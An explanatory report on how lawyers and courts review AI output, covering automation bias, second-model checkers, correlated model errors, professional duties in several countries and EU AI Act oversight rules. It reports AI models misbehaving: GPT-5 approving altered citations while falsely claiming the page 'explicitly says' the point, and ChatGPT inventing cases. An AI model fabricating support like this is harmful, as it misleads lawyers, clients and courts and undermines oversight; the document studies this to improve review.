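A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. This is a form of cognitive forcing, researchers' term for measures, such as forced pauses, that interrupt automatic acceptance. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

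Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles, stated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. They got 37.0% right on their own and only 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answers, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

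The main drawback of reviewing the whole contract before opening the tool's report is that it saves the lawyer no time. It is quicker to write down only the questions before opening the report. The freezer company's lawyer could spend five minutes with the director listing the losses that would hurt the company most, and "recall after a bad batch" would be near the top. She would then look for who pays for a recall, which the green mark next to clause 14 doesn't show.

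Forced pauses, such as locking a tool's "approve" button for a minute, are easier to introduce. *VArify* (2026) notes that such measures encourage reflection but don't show the user where the fault is. Extra time alone may not make a reviewer suspicious, since it didn't in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A one-minute lock on each of 80 clauses would take an hour and twenty minutes, which the lawyer could better spend reading the schedules.

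### A second model as checker

Asking another AI model to check the first is cheap and works well for some errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. He then gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page or case and asked whether it supported the point. When he substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error at least 93% of the time. When he changed only the page number within the same case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

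The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic, and they also invented support. In one example, the citation should have led to a rule about reading statements in context, but the altered page reference led to a discussion of competition between casinos in Atlantic City. OpenAI's GPT-5 approved it and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something it did not. GPT-5 made such claims for about two-thirds of the altered page references it missed. A lawyer who read only the checker's reasons would have had no cause to doubt them.

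Telling the models to check the exact page helped them find more errors, but they also flagged more correct citations. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of which give the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95, based on the rates Verma measured on court opinions. With the stricter instructions, it would catch three or four and wrongly flag about 19. Newer models have surpassed all of those he tested, but a firm should still measure both rates before it relies on a checker.

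Some of this work doesn't need a model. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed an altered reference that included a quotation, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page, so a plain text search like the one in the evidence-first method would have found the problem.

The checker may also share the first model's mistakes. When two models agree, their agreement looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

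A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two models each judge whether a clause is acceptable, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of clauses and both right on 81%. They would agree on 82% of clauses, and only 1.2% of those shared answers would be wrong. But the failures of models in Legal Research Bench had a correlation of 0.40. With that correlation, both models would be wrong on

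0.1² + 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6%

of clauses and both right on 84.6%. About 5.2% of the answers on which they agreed would then be wrong. A second opinion that agrees would roughly halve the risk, when independent errors would have cut it by almost nine-tenths.

Choosing a checker from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes, although accurate models tend to err together even across companies. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. The best mixed group scored 93.0%, and the best group built from a single model scored 87.2%.

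The second model also needs a different task. If the freezer company's lawyer gives it the first tool's report and asks whether the reasoning is sound, it will review only clause 14. She should instead give it the whole contract and ask for every provision that could make the company pay more than the cap.

### Uncertainty flags and planted errors

A tool can warn its users when it is unsure. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier research in which a permanent disclaimer helped people rely on AI more appropriately, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people used 62.6% of the verdicts the AI gave with high certainty and 46.5% of those it gave with low certainty. Adding written explanations of the uncertainty made no measurable difference, and some participants found them confusing.

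Cohen and colleagues found mixed results when they displayed a probability for each possible answer. In the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the most of any format, but the differences between formats could have been due to chance. On the LSAT questions, they scored 47.0%, no better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

Uncertainty flags do little to help lawyers catch omissions. A tool that never retrieved Schedule 3 has no basis for flagging clause 14 as uncertain, because the clause is clear and matches the playbook. A warning that the tool had searched only ten of the sixty pages would help the lawyer more than "95% confident".

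A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Raworth, who co-founded the legal AI company Mary Technology, suggests a similar exercise in *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* (2026). A firm would run a new tool on a finished matter whose gaps and conflicts it already knows, and record what the tool finds and misses. The firm could then give the tool's report to lawyers who had not worked on the matter and see which misses they notice.

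A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a lawyer's detection rate. If she finds seven of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If she finds 35 of 50, the range narrows to between 55% and 82%. Each error also takes time to prepare, and a firm that plants errors in live work must make sure that none reaches a client.

The exercise also lets the firm tell reviewers immediately what they missed, which is the kind of feedback that seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

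### Time, expertise and authority

Even a well-designed tool needs a reviewer with time to use it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers who filed invented citations have told courts they lacked the time to check them. A firm should set the time for review before it agrees a deadline, and base that time on the length of the document and the size of the possible loss. For the freezer contract, two minutes a page would come to two hours. If Sales has promised a signature in thirty minutes, someone senior should decide whether to move the deadline or accept the risk of a shorter review, so that the lawyer doesn't have to make that decision.

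Extra pay can't make up for a lack of expertise. Before recruiting law students, Nielsen and colleagues tried their task on ordinary online workers, whose accuracy was very low even when their pay depended on it. Students in the Los Angeles trial prepared with real case files and practiced on both acceptable and defective claims. A company could train its contract reviewers the same way, using its own past contracts. For the freezer contract, the review also needs someone from production who knows how often boards fail.

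The reviewer must be able to stop the contract. The company should need her approval to send it for signature, and she should be able to withhold approval over any clause, whatever colour the tool gave it. The director can still overrule her, since he may have good commercial reasons to accept the recall risk, but he should do so in writing so that he makes the decision knowingly.

A written record helps later reviewers see what the first one did. It should list which version she read, which parts she read in full, what she searched for, and why she accepted or rejected each important recommendation. A company that asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees will probably get fewer disagreements, as in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. It should also ask for a sentence explaining each important approval, such as "No other provision removes the cap; I read all the schedules",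 which the reviewer could not honestly write without opening Schedule 3.

Records can also become a formality. Nielsen and colleagues cite an earlier study estimating that roughly half of the practitioners required to use risk assessment tools complied only formally, often making decisions that did not match the tool's result. A manager will learn more by occasionally asking a reviewer to explain a particular approval than by counting completed forms.

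The company needs proof that it sends the version the lawyer approved. Software can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, when the lawyer approves the contract and again just before the director signs. If someone attached last week's draft, the codes will differ. They will also differ if someone saved the file again in another format, so the company also needs a program that compares the two texts and shows what changed. A similar check could have caught the uncorrected draft in the Florida appeal that Hopkins describes.

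### Whether vendors should share the burden

Lawyers can't build most of these features themselves. Raworth accepts that lawyers remain responsible for the work they use, but argues that the companies that sell legal AI should be responsible for making it practical to check. If a lawyer has to reopen the whole file and repeat the search to find out what the system missed, he writes, the vendor has transferred the burden of verification to its customer. He cites a 2026 survey of 850 senior legal professionals, 67% of whom worried that this burden could outweigh the efficiency gains from AI.

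In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (2026), Colbert, who runs a litigation product at Thomson Reuters, also leaves responsibility with the lawyer and describes the tools her company supplies to help. A ledger tracks every source the AI draws on and confirms that the AI read each one. A function called Verify shows each assertion in a research report next to the relevant passages and suggests further research. She gives no figures on how many errors lawyers catch with these features.

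Colbert and Raworth are both promoting their own products, and they emphasise different risks. Colbert stresses the quality of the underlying legal sources, which matters for research but would not help anyone find Schedule 3 in a private contract. Raworth's point is more relevant to that task. He argues that a source link shows what supports a statement but not what the system never searched, could not read or failed to find. He wants vendors to show which documents a system processed, which it left out and where it found conflicts.

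The best argument for this division of work is that a vendor can build a search log once for all its customers, while a lawyer without one has to reconstruct the search for every contract. The vendor's software also holds information the lawyer can't get elsewhere, such as which pages it failed to read. But the vendor doesn't know the freezer company's business, so it can't judge whether clause 14 is acceptable.

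Better verification features may encourage lawyers to check less. If a tool quotes a contract clause correctly and labels the quotation "verified", a busy lawyer could still assume that someone had checked the whole recommendation. Vendors can reduce this risk by stating exactly what the software checked, for instance "quotation found on page 12; schedules not searched".

Neither author proposes that vendors pay when reviewers miss a tool's mistake. The vendor would share the work of verification, but the freezer company, and perhaps its lawyer, would still bear the loss from a recall. The vendor therefore has less reason to spend money on a search log than on a faster first draft, unless customers insist on the log. Customers can do this by making the log a term of the contract and testing the tool on one of their own finished matters before they pay.

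## What professional duties require of the adviser

A lawyer who passes on a wrong AI recommendation is as responsible for it as if she had written it. Courts and professional bodies in the United States, England and Wales, and Australia have reached that position mainly by applying lawyers' existing duties. They have been much clearer about who is responsible for a mistake than about how much checking is enough.

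### The American rules

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adapt and enforce. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA explained how the rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it is the closest thing American lawyers have to a national standard.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which according to the ABA includes a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can do and where it fails. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives an example close to the freezer contract. A lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided she first checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

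The ABA doesn't suggest how large the test should be, and a small one proves little. Suppose she tries the tool on 20 contracts and finds no mistakes. A tool that fails on 14% of contracts would still pass that test about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ = 0.049), so she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, she would need about 300 contracts without a mistake. She would also learn little about how the tool handles exceptions in a quality schedule unless some of the sample contracts had them.

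Rule 2.1 requires independent professional judgment. The ABA warns that lawyers may not leave tasks that require such judgment entirely to an AI tool. If the freezer company's lawyer forwards the green grade on clause 14 without forming her own view, she breaks this duty even if the grade is right.

Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers, staff and outside services they rely on meet professional standards. The ABA expects firms to set clear policies on AI use and to train people in them. A supervisor is personally responsible for a subordinate's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

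Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of law to a court or to leave one uncorrected. She must also disclose binding decisions that go directly against her client if the other side hasn't cited them, but only those she knows about. If the lawyer for the haulage company with the broken trailers didn't know about a Virginia decision against it because an AI tool missed it, she wouldn't breach this duty, but failing to find the decision would be a failure of competence.

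Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, her legal contentions are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. If she hasn't made that inquiry, a judge can sanction her and, normally, her firm. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 said these include how much time the signer had and whether she depended on another lawyer. Rule 11 doesn't cover advice given outside court, such as telling a director that a contract clause is acceptable.

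### Checking and delegating in England

The leading English decision on AI research is *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a homeless man's claim against a council, a trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it "may". She denied using AI tools for her research, and the court never established where the cases came from.

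The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The claimant did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor put it into a witness statement without checking. Of 45 citations in the papers before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. They expressly included advising clients, so the duty covers lawyers who never go to court. It also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for relying on a trainee's. The judges doubted that a tax tribunal's suggestion, telling the tool not to answer when unsure, would reduce the risk much.

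For a contract, the authoritative source is the contract itself. A lawyer can check the quotation of clause 14 against it in seconds, but cannot look up in a database whether the clause is acceptable. *Ayinde* is therefore easier to apply to a statement of law than to a recommendation.

The High Court also found that the paralegal on the housing case was not at fault, because she had referred everything to her supervisor and followed his instructions. It referred the supervisor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), because the council had told him plainly that the cases did not exist and his response was inadequate. The judges said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and that courts would ask in future whether they had.

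A second line of English cases concerns delegation. Only authorised people may "carry on the conduct of litigation", and in 2025 a High Court judge ruled that unauthorised staff could help a solicitor do this but could not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others*, holding that unauthorised staff can perform these tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer who keeps responsibility and supervises them properly. Sometimes the lawyer must approve each step in advance, but for routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough.

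Sampling works well for supervising a paralegal who habitually skips the schedules, because almost any file will show the habit. It works less well for a tool that usually reads everything but occasionally misses an exception. If the tool has missed a serious exception in two of 200 contracts and the supervisor reads a sample of 20, she has only about a one-in-five chance of seeing either of those two contracts.

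*Mazur* concerned people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. It also dealt only with the conduct of litigation, which the Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* describes as limited to formal steps in proceedings. The parties to the appeal largely agreed that legal advice falls outside this category, so contract review does too. Datoo doubts that a named lawyer is conducting the litigation at all when software chooses the next procedural step, drafts the document and triggers the filing while the lawyer barely looks.

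The court left the details of supervision to the regulators, and the SRA's *Response to Mazur v CILEX judgment* (2026) promised a review of its guidance. The Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* note warns firms not to wait, because poor supervision can still lead to criminal liability, regulatory action and disputes over costs. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts that firms will face closer questions about whether they can show they controlled the systems they used.

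### Australia's checklist

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), issued on 16 April, is more specific about what to check. If AI helped to prepare a court document, the court expects the person responsible for it to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the point made, that the evidence exists and is likely to be admissible, and that any chronology is accurate. A party may plead only facts that it reasonably considers it can prove. These expectations also apply to people without lawyers.

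A reviewer who works through this list should catch invented cases, misdescribed authorities and many errors of fact. No item on it directly covers whether an important authority is missing, although the court says the list is not exhaustive. The court also warns that an AI tool may confirm that information is accurate when it isn't, so asking the tool to check itself provides little assurance.

Parties must disclose only some uses of AI, such as summarising or analysing the information on which a witness relies. But everyone must be ready to tell the court which tool they used, how and for what purpose, so lawyers need to keep some record. England may adopt a similar rule. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended in October that parties declare the use of AI in preparing witness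 statements and expert reports. A judge would learn from the declaration that AI was involved, but not whether anyone had checked its work.

Lawyers who ignore the Australian practice note risk costs orders and professional consequences. Raworth mentions that the state regulator had already varied a Victorian lawyer's practising certificate in 2025, after inaccurate AI-generated authorities and summaries reached a family court.

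### How review failed

The May 2026 judgment in *Cork v Smith*, a case Joanna Goodman describes in the Law Society Gazette, shows a failed review in unusual detail because the judge could read the AI chat transcript. A junior associate at Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, used an AI tool the firm was piloting to prepare material for the insolvency court. The tool gave repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. When the judge queried a citation, the associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case did not know that the associate had used AI. The firm apologised and reported itself to the SRA.

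The warnings failed because the associate could ignore them and nobody else saw them. A supervisor who had known the associate had used AI might have asked to see the cases. Addleshaw Goddard, another large firm, tells its lawyers to say when they have used AI, confirm that they have checked the output, and be able to produce the sources. The next reviewer can then at least ask for those sources.

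In *Mata v Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first made fake citations notorious, a court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited. He made the mistake of asking ChatGPT, which had generated them, to summarise them. In *Lacey v State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a judge questioned two authorities in a brief. This was evidence that nobody had checked the brief, but the lawyers removed only those two authorities and filed it again with several other AI errors still in it.

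Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer at the London firm Stewarts, suggests in the Law Society Gazette that supervisors ask which sources informed a piece of work and what its author did to verify it, because polished AI prose makes weak work hard to spot. Many supervisors apparently don't ask yet, since much day-to-day supervision of AI still resembles pre-AI supervision, according to Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026).

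### What the case count leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Goodman reports that it held 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the United Kingdom. Most involved fabricated case law. Williams gives a figure of over 2,293 incidents, which is probably a later count.

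A mistake gets into the database only if someone files it in court, someone else notices it and a judge writes about it. Invented cases easily meet these conditions, because the other side has every reason to look up the authorities cited against it, and a case that isn't in any legal database is hard to explain away. A real case that the lawyer has slightly misdescribed may pass as ordinary advocacy, and the other side has no reason to mention a helpful argument she left out. So the database shows that courts often catch fabricated citations, but not how common they are among AI errors. Nor does it show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

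Opponents aren't a dependable check either. In a Mississippi case from June 2026, there were errors on both sides.

Contract advice is almost entirely absent. In a LinkedIn post that Goodman quotes, David Howorth of Avvoka, which sells contract software, argues that a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the deal is harder to spot than an invented case. Alex Smith of iManage, another legal software company, adds that opponents tend to expose mistakes in court, while mistakes in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong. The freezer manufacturer's lawyers will read Schedule 3 too, but they wrote it and have no reason to complain. The mistake might emerge only after a recall, and the company might then settle privately.

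### When the client sues

To win a negligence claim, a client must show that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and so caused them a loss. Perrault sees no sign of a separate standard for AI-assisted work. She expects fewer future claims over cases invented by AI than over clauses that look sound but weaken the client's position, or summaries that omit an important qualification. Courts may then ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using an AI tool of that kind would have noticed the problem.

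The freezer company's lawyer would probably lose on that question, because anyone advising on a liability cap should look for exceptions to it, and she did not open the schedules. She would have a better defence if she had explained what a review of clause 14 alone would leave out, and the director had then asked for only that review, for a small fee.

The firm's records could help either the adviser or a client who sues her. According to Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty*, clients who sue are likely to ask for the prompts, outputs and edits, the firm's policies and training logs, and evidence of any checks. A note that she had read every schedule would help the adviser, while a log showing that she approved a 60-page contract 90 seconds after opening the report would help the client, as would a policy requiring checks that nobody carried out.

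The client must also prove what he lost. English courts follow *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons*, a 1995 decision about solicitors who failed to warn a buyer that a contract left it exposed to certain liabilities. The director has to show that he would probably have tried to renegotiate if his lawyer had warned him. He needs to show only a real chance that the customer would have agreed, and the court awards damages in proportion to that chance. If the recall cost $2 million and the cap would have limited the company's liability to $300,000, the lost protection was worth $1.7 million. If there was a 40% chance that the customer would have agreed, the award would be $680,000.

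He could also run out of time to sue. English law generally gives him six years, and the period can begin when he signs the contract, long before any recall. If he could not reasonably have known about the problem at first, he has three years from the date he could have known, but no more than fifteen years from the negligent act.

If he sues in time, he has a good chance of collecting the money, because solicitors in England and Wales must carry insurance. According to Solicitors Journal, the SRA's minimum terms make it hard for insurers to exclude mistakes made with AI. The journal also reports little public data on claims insurers have paid because of generative AI. That lack of data is weak evidence that AI-assisted contracts are sound, since most of them are only a few years old.

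### What the client must be told

Under the ABA's rules, the client sets the goals of the work, and the lawyer must explain matters well enough for him to make informed decisions. Formal Opinion 512 requires her to tell him about her use of AI if he asks, if their agreement requires it, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. She does not have to mention every use. She also needs his informed consent before giving his confidential information to a tool that learns from what users enter.

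English rules are looser. Solicitors Journal reports that the SRA requires no specific disclosure about generative AI, while the Law Society advises solicitors and clients to decide together whether and how to use it.

The freezer company's director learns little from being told that his lawyer used AI. She would help him more by saying, "The tool graded the cap as acceptable, and I have read clause 14 but not the schedules." He could then pay her to read the rest, read it himself or take the risk. If she has read Schedule 3, he needs to know what it does and roughly what a recall might cost. Whether to accept that risk is a business decision for him to make.

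How a lawyer bills affects how much she checks. The ABA says a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends, including time reviewing AI output, but not for the time the tool saved. If AI cuts a five-hour draft to one hour and checking takes two, she may bill three hours. Under a fixed fee, the two hours of checking reduce her profit, so a client who negotiates a low fixed fee because the firm uses AI may get less review.

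Some clients now arrive with AI advice, which legal privilege may not protect from disclosure. Perrault says that speakers at a London disputes conference in 2026 repeatedly described lawyers being asked to validate such analyses. Once a solicitor adopts one, she is responsible for it. She also starts with someone else's answer, which tends to anchor her judgment, and her client already believes it. The solicitor in the Qatari bank case relied on his client for the law, reversing their usual roles.

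### Whether avoiding AI could be careless

If AI can find problems that lawyers miss, a lawyer who refuses to use it may be failing her client. The ABA calls it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. Perrault thinks using AI responsibly may become part of the standard expected of lawyers. She adds that clients are unlikely to pay for work that properly supervised technology could do more efficiently.

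American courts have applied this reasoning to other technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judges held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The argument is strong for cheap checks that add to a lawyer's own reading. A second model could search all sixty pages of the freezer contract for exceptions to the cap. If that search would have found Schedule 3, the director's new lawyers will ask why the previous lawyer didn't run it. The argument is much weaker when AI would replace the lawyer's reading. In the trials of legal work, AI made law students faster and often improved their writing, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Better models will strengthen the case for using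 AI, though a client can still have good reasons to forbid it, such as confidentiality.

Common practice doesn't protect a lawyer who reviews AI output carelessly either. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, reported in 1984, the Privy Council found Hong Kong solicitors negligent for handing over a client's money on another solicitor's promise, although most local firms did the same. The risk was foreseeable and they could easily have avoided it. If most firms approve green clauses unread, a court could reason the same way.

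### Liability as a safeguard

The simplest argument for human review is that a lawyer who is held responsible for mistakes will take care to find them. This is partly true. After the *Ayinde* hearing, the law centre's chief executive told his staff to check every citation that barristers gave them, which they had never done before. The wider effect is hard to judge from the number of reported cases, because that number is growing along with the number of lawyers who use AI.

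Even a strong motive doesn't always lead lawyers to check AI output. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports that a registered foreign lawyer used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, with his career at stake. Money and reputation don't guarantee a check either. Velatir, which sells AI oversight tools, reports in its post *Sullivan and Cromwell, fake citations, and why lawyers still need human review* that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, submitted a bankruptcy filing with fake AI-generated citations in April 2026.

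In contract work, the lawyer's motive to read carefully is weaker to begin with. In the earlier calculation, reading the whole freezer contract cost $1,200 and was worth about $1,650 to the client. But the lawyer won't bear all of his loss. He may never trace it to her or may decide not to sue, and her insurer would pay most of any award. If she expects to bear 30% of the loss, reading the contract is worth about $500 to her, and on money alone she would skip it. Professional pride and fear of the regulator will make many lawyers read it anyway.

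Being liable for a document also doesn't give an adviser more time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware on a brief that cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in Delaware. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

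That outcome seems fair to him, but it does little for oversight. He was responsible for the brief and apparently had almost no chance to check it, so his name on it falsely reassured the court. Some lawyers would have a reason to accept documents late if judges always excused people in his position. Consistent punishment would give local counsel more reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier, though the lawyers who control the timetable might still send them late. A court can address the delay more directly by sanctioning whoever caused it, and a firm can do so by refusing to file anything its reviewer has had for less than a day.

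Ability is the harder problem. A lawyer who doesn't know that bad batches are the freezer company's main risk could read Schedule 3 carefully and still underrate it. The partners in *Cork v Smith* were responsible for the associate's work, but they didn't know there was AI output to check. Larger penalties might make lawyers like these more anxious, or improve their record-keeping, without helping them find the error. The penalties could help indirectly if firms responded by buying better tools or giving reviewers more time.

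Defenders of liability reasonably reply that nobody forces an adviser to accept work she can't verify. She can refuse the job, do it without AI or insist on more time. The duty of competence in effect requires her to do one of these, and if she signs anyway, she has chosen the risk. This seems right for a partner who decides what work her firm takes on and which tools it uses. It also answers part of Datoo's complaint that lawyers absorb blame like a fuse, because a lawyer, unlike a fuse, can refuse.

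The reply is less convincing when applied to people with less power. An associate who refuses a partner's deadline, or an in-house lawyer who blocks a sale, may personally suffer for it, and the employer can often find someone else to approve the document. Refusing can also hurt clients. If Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, turned away every case it couldn't check thoroughly, some homeless people would have no lawyer.

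The reply also depends on the adviser knowing what she can't verify. When the tool reports that it found no Virginia decision against her client, she can see that she would have to repeat the search to be sure. She gets no such warning from the green mark on clause 14, because the clause is short, clear and easy to check against company policy, so she would accept the mark in good faith.

The ABA's Rule 1.2 lets a lawyer limit the scope of her work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent, so she doesn't always have to choose between a full review and a refusal. The freezer company's lawyer could agree to review only the clauses on liability, payment and termination for a fixed fee. But exceptions in the schedules could cancel the liability cap, so a limit that excluded the schedules would probably be unreasonable unless she told the director about that risk.

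## What AI and data protection law count as meaningful review

Professional duties make a lawyer responsible for her review but leave open much of what it must involve. Two other bodies of law are more specific, though contract review mostly falls outside both. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists what the people who oversee certain AI systems must be able to do. Data protection law gives people rights against automated decisions about them, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a human must contribute before a decision counts as human.

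### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a class the Act defines mainly by a system's purpose. The provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must have five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Suppose a European court used an assistant like the one Stanford researchers built for debt cases in Los Angeles, which tells staff whether a claim satisfies each legal requirement.

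The court's staff would have to understand what the assistant can and can't do, and be able to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The provider must state in its instructions how accurate the assistant is and when it is likely to fail. Staff need to know which requirements the assistant gets wrong most often, and whether it tends to miss defects or raise false alarms, so an average accuracy figure would not be much use.

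The Act also names automation bias and requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of it, especially when a system recommends decisions for humans to take. A provider might try to create that awareness with an on-screen warning, but awareness is a weak safeguard, and in the experiments on deference the clearest improvement came with payment and immediate feedback.

Staff must also be able to interpret the output correctly. "Not satisfied" could mean that the file disproves the point, or that the software never retrieved the page that proves it. A clerk who can't tell these apart will reject valid claims.

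The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider can supply an override button, but only the court can authorize a clerk to use it. Finally, staff must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This adds little when a clerk is looking at one recommendation, which she can ignore, but it matters more if the assistant works through thousands of files overnight and starts misreading a new form.

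Article 14 lets the provider build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover competence and the freedom to refuse fairly well. They address time only through the vague word "support", and nothing requires the overseer to have a motive to check the outputs. A court that gave its staff four minutes for a 55-page file could still argue that it had complied. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch. It has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

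Article 14 does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a case checker in 2027 might therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applies.

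### Which legal tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8 includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, where an impartial body outside the courts handles the dispute.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place tools meant for parties and their lawyers outside point 8, even tools that prepare documents for a court, because parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Contract review is even more clearly outside it, because no court is involved. Some legal tools could fall under other entries in the list. For example, a system that recommends which employees to dismiss would probably be high-risk as an employment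 tool, even if a company's lawyers used it.

For courts, the Commission's draft distinguishes between finding the law and applying it. The high-risk class includes systems that analyse the facts of a case, select precedents and suggest how they apply, as well as systems that draft decisions in small claims. It excludes software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases according to judges' workloads, and it generally excludes keyword searches of past judgments. The draft also covers court-appointed experts, but not experts hired by a party.

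In dispute resolution, an AI tool's risk category depends on whether the outcome has legal effects for at least one side. An arbitrator's award generally binds both sides, so a tool that helps an arbitrator apply the law is high-risk. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, and in that case a tool for mediators is not high-risk.

A vendor's software can therefore be high-risk when sold to a court but not when sold to the law firms that appear there. This distinction is defensible because a judge imposes a result on people who can't choose another judge, while a client can reject his lawyer's advice or hire someone else. Opponents in court also tend to expose lawyers' mistakes. Both arguments are weaker for contracts, because mistakes can stay hidden for years and a director who doesn't know that his lawyer missed Schedule 3 won't look for another lawyer.

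The draft could still change. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the European Commission published it on 19 May, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in a companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

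### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

The Commission's position is that a court assistant can be high-risk even if a judge makes every decision. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and putting a human in the process doesn't change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a vendor could escape that requirement just by promising oversight.

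A provider can escape in another way, by showing that the system does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing a file

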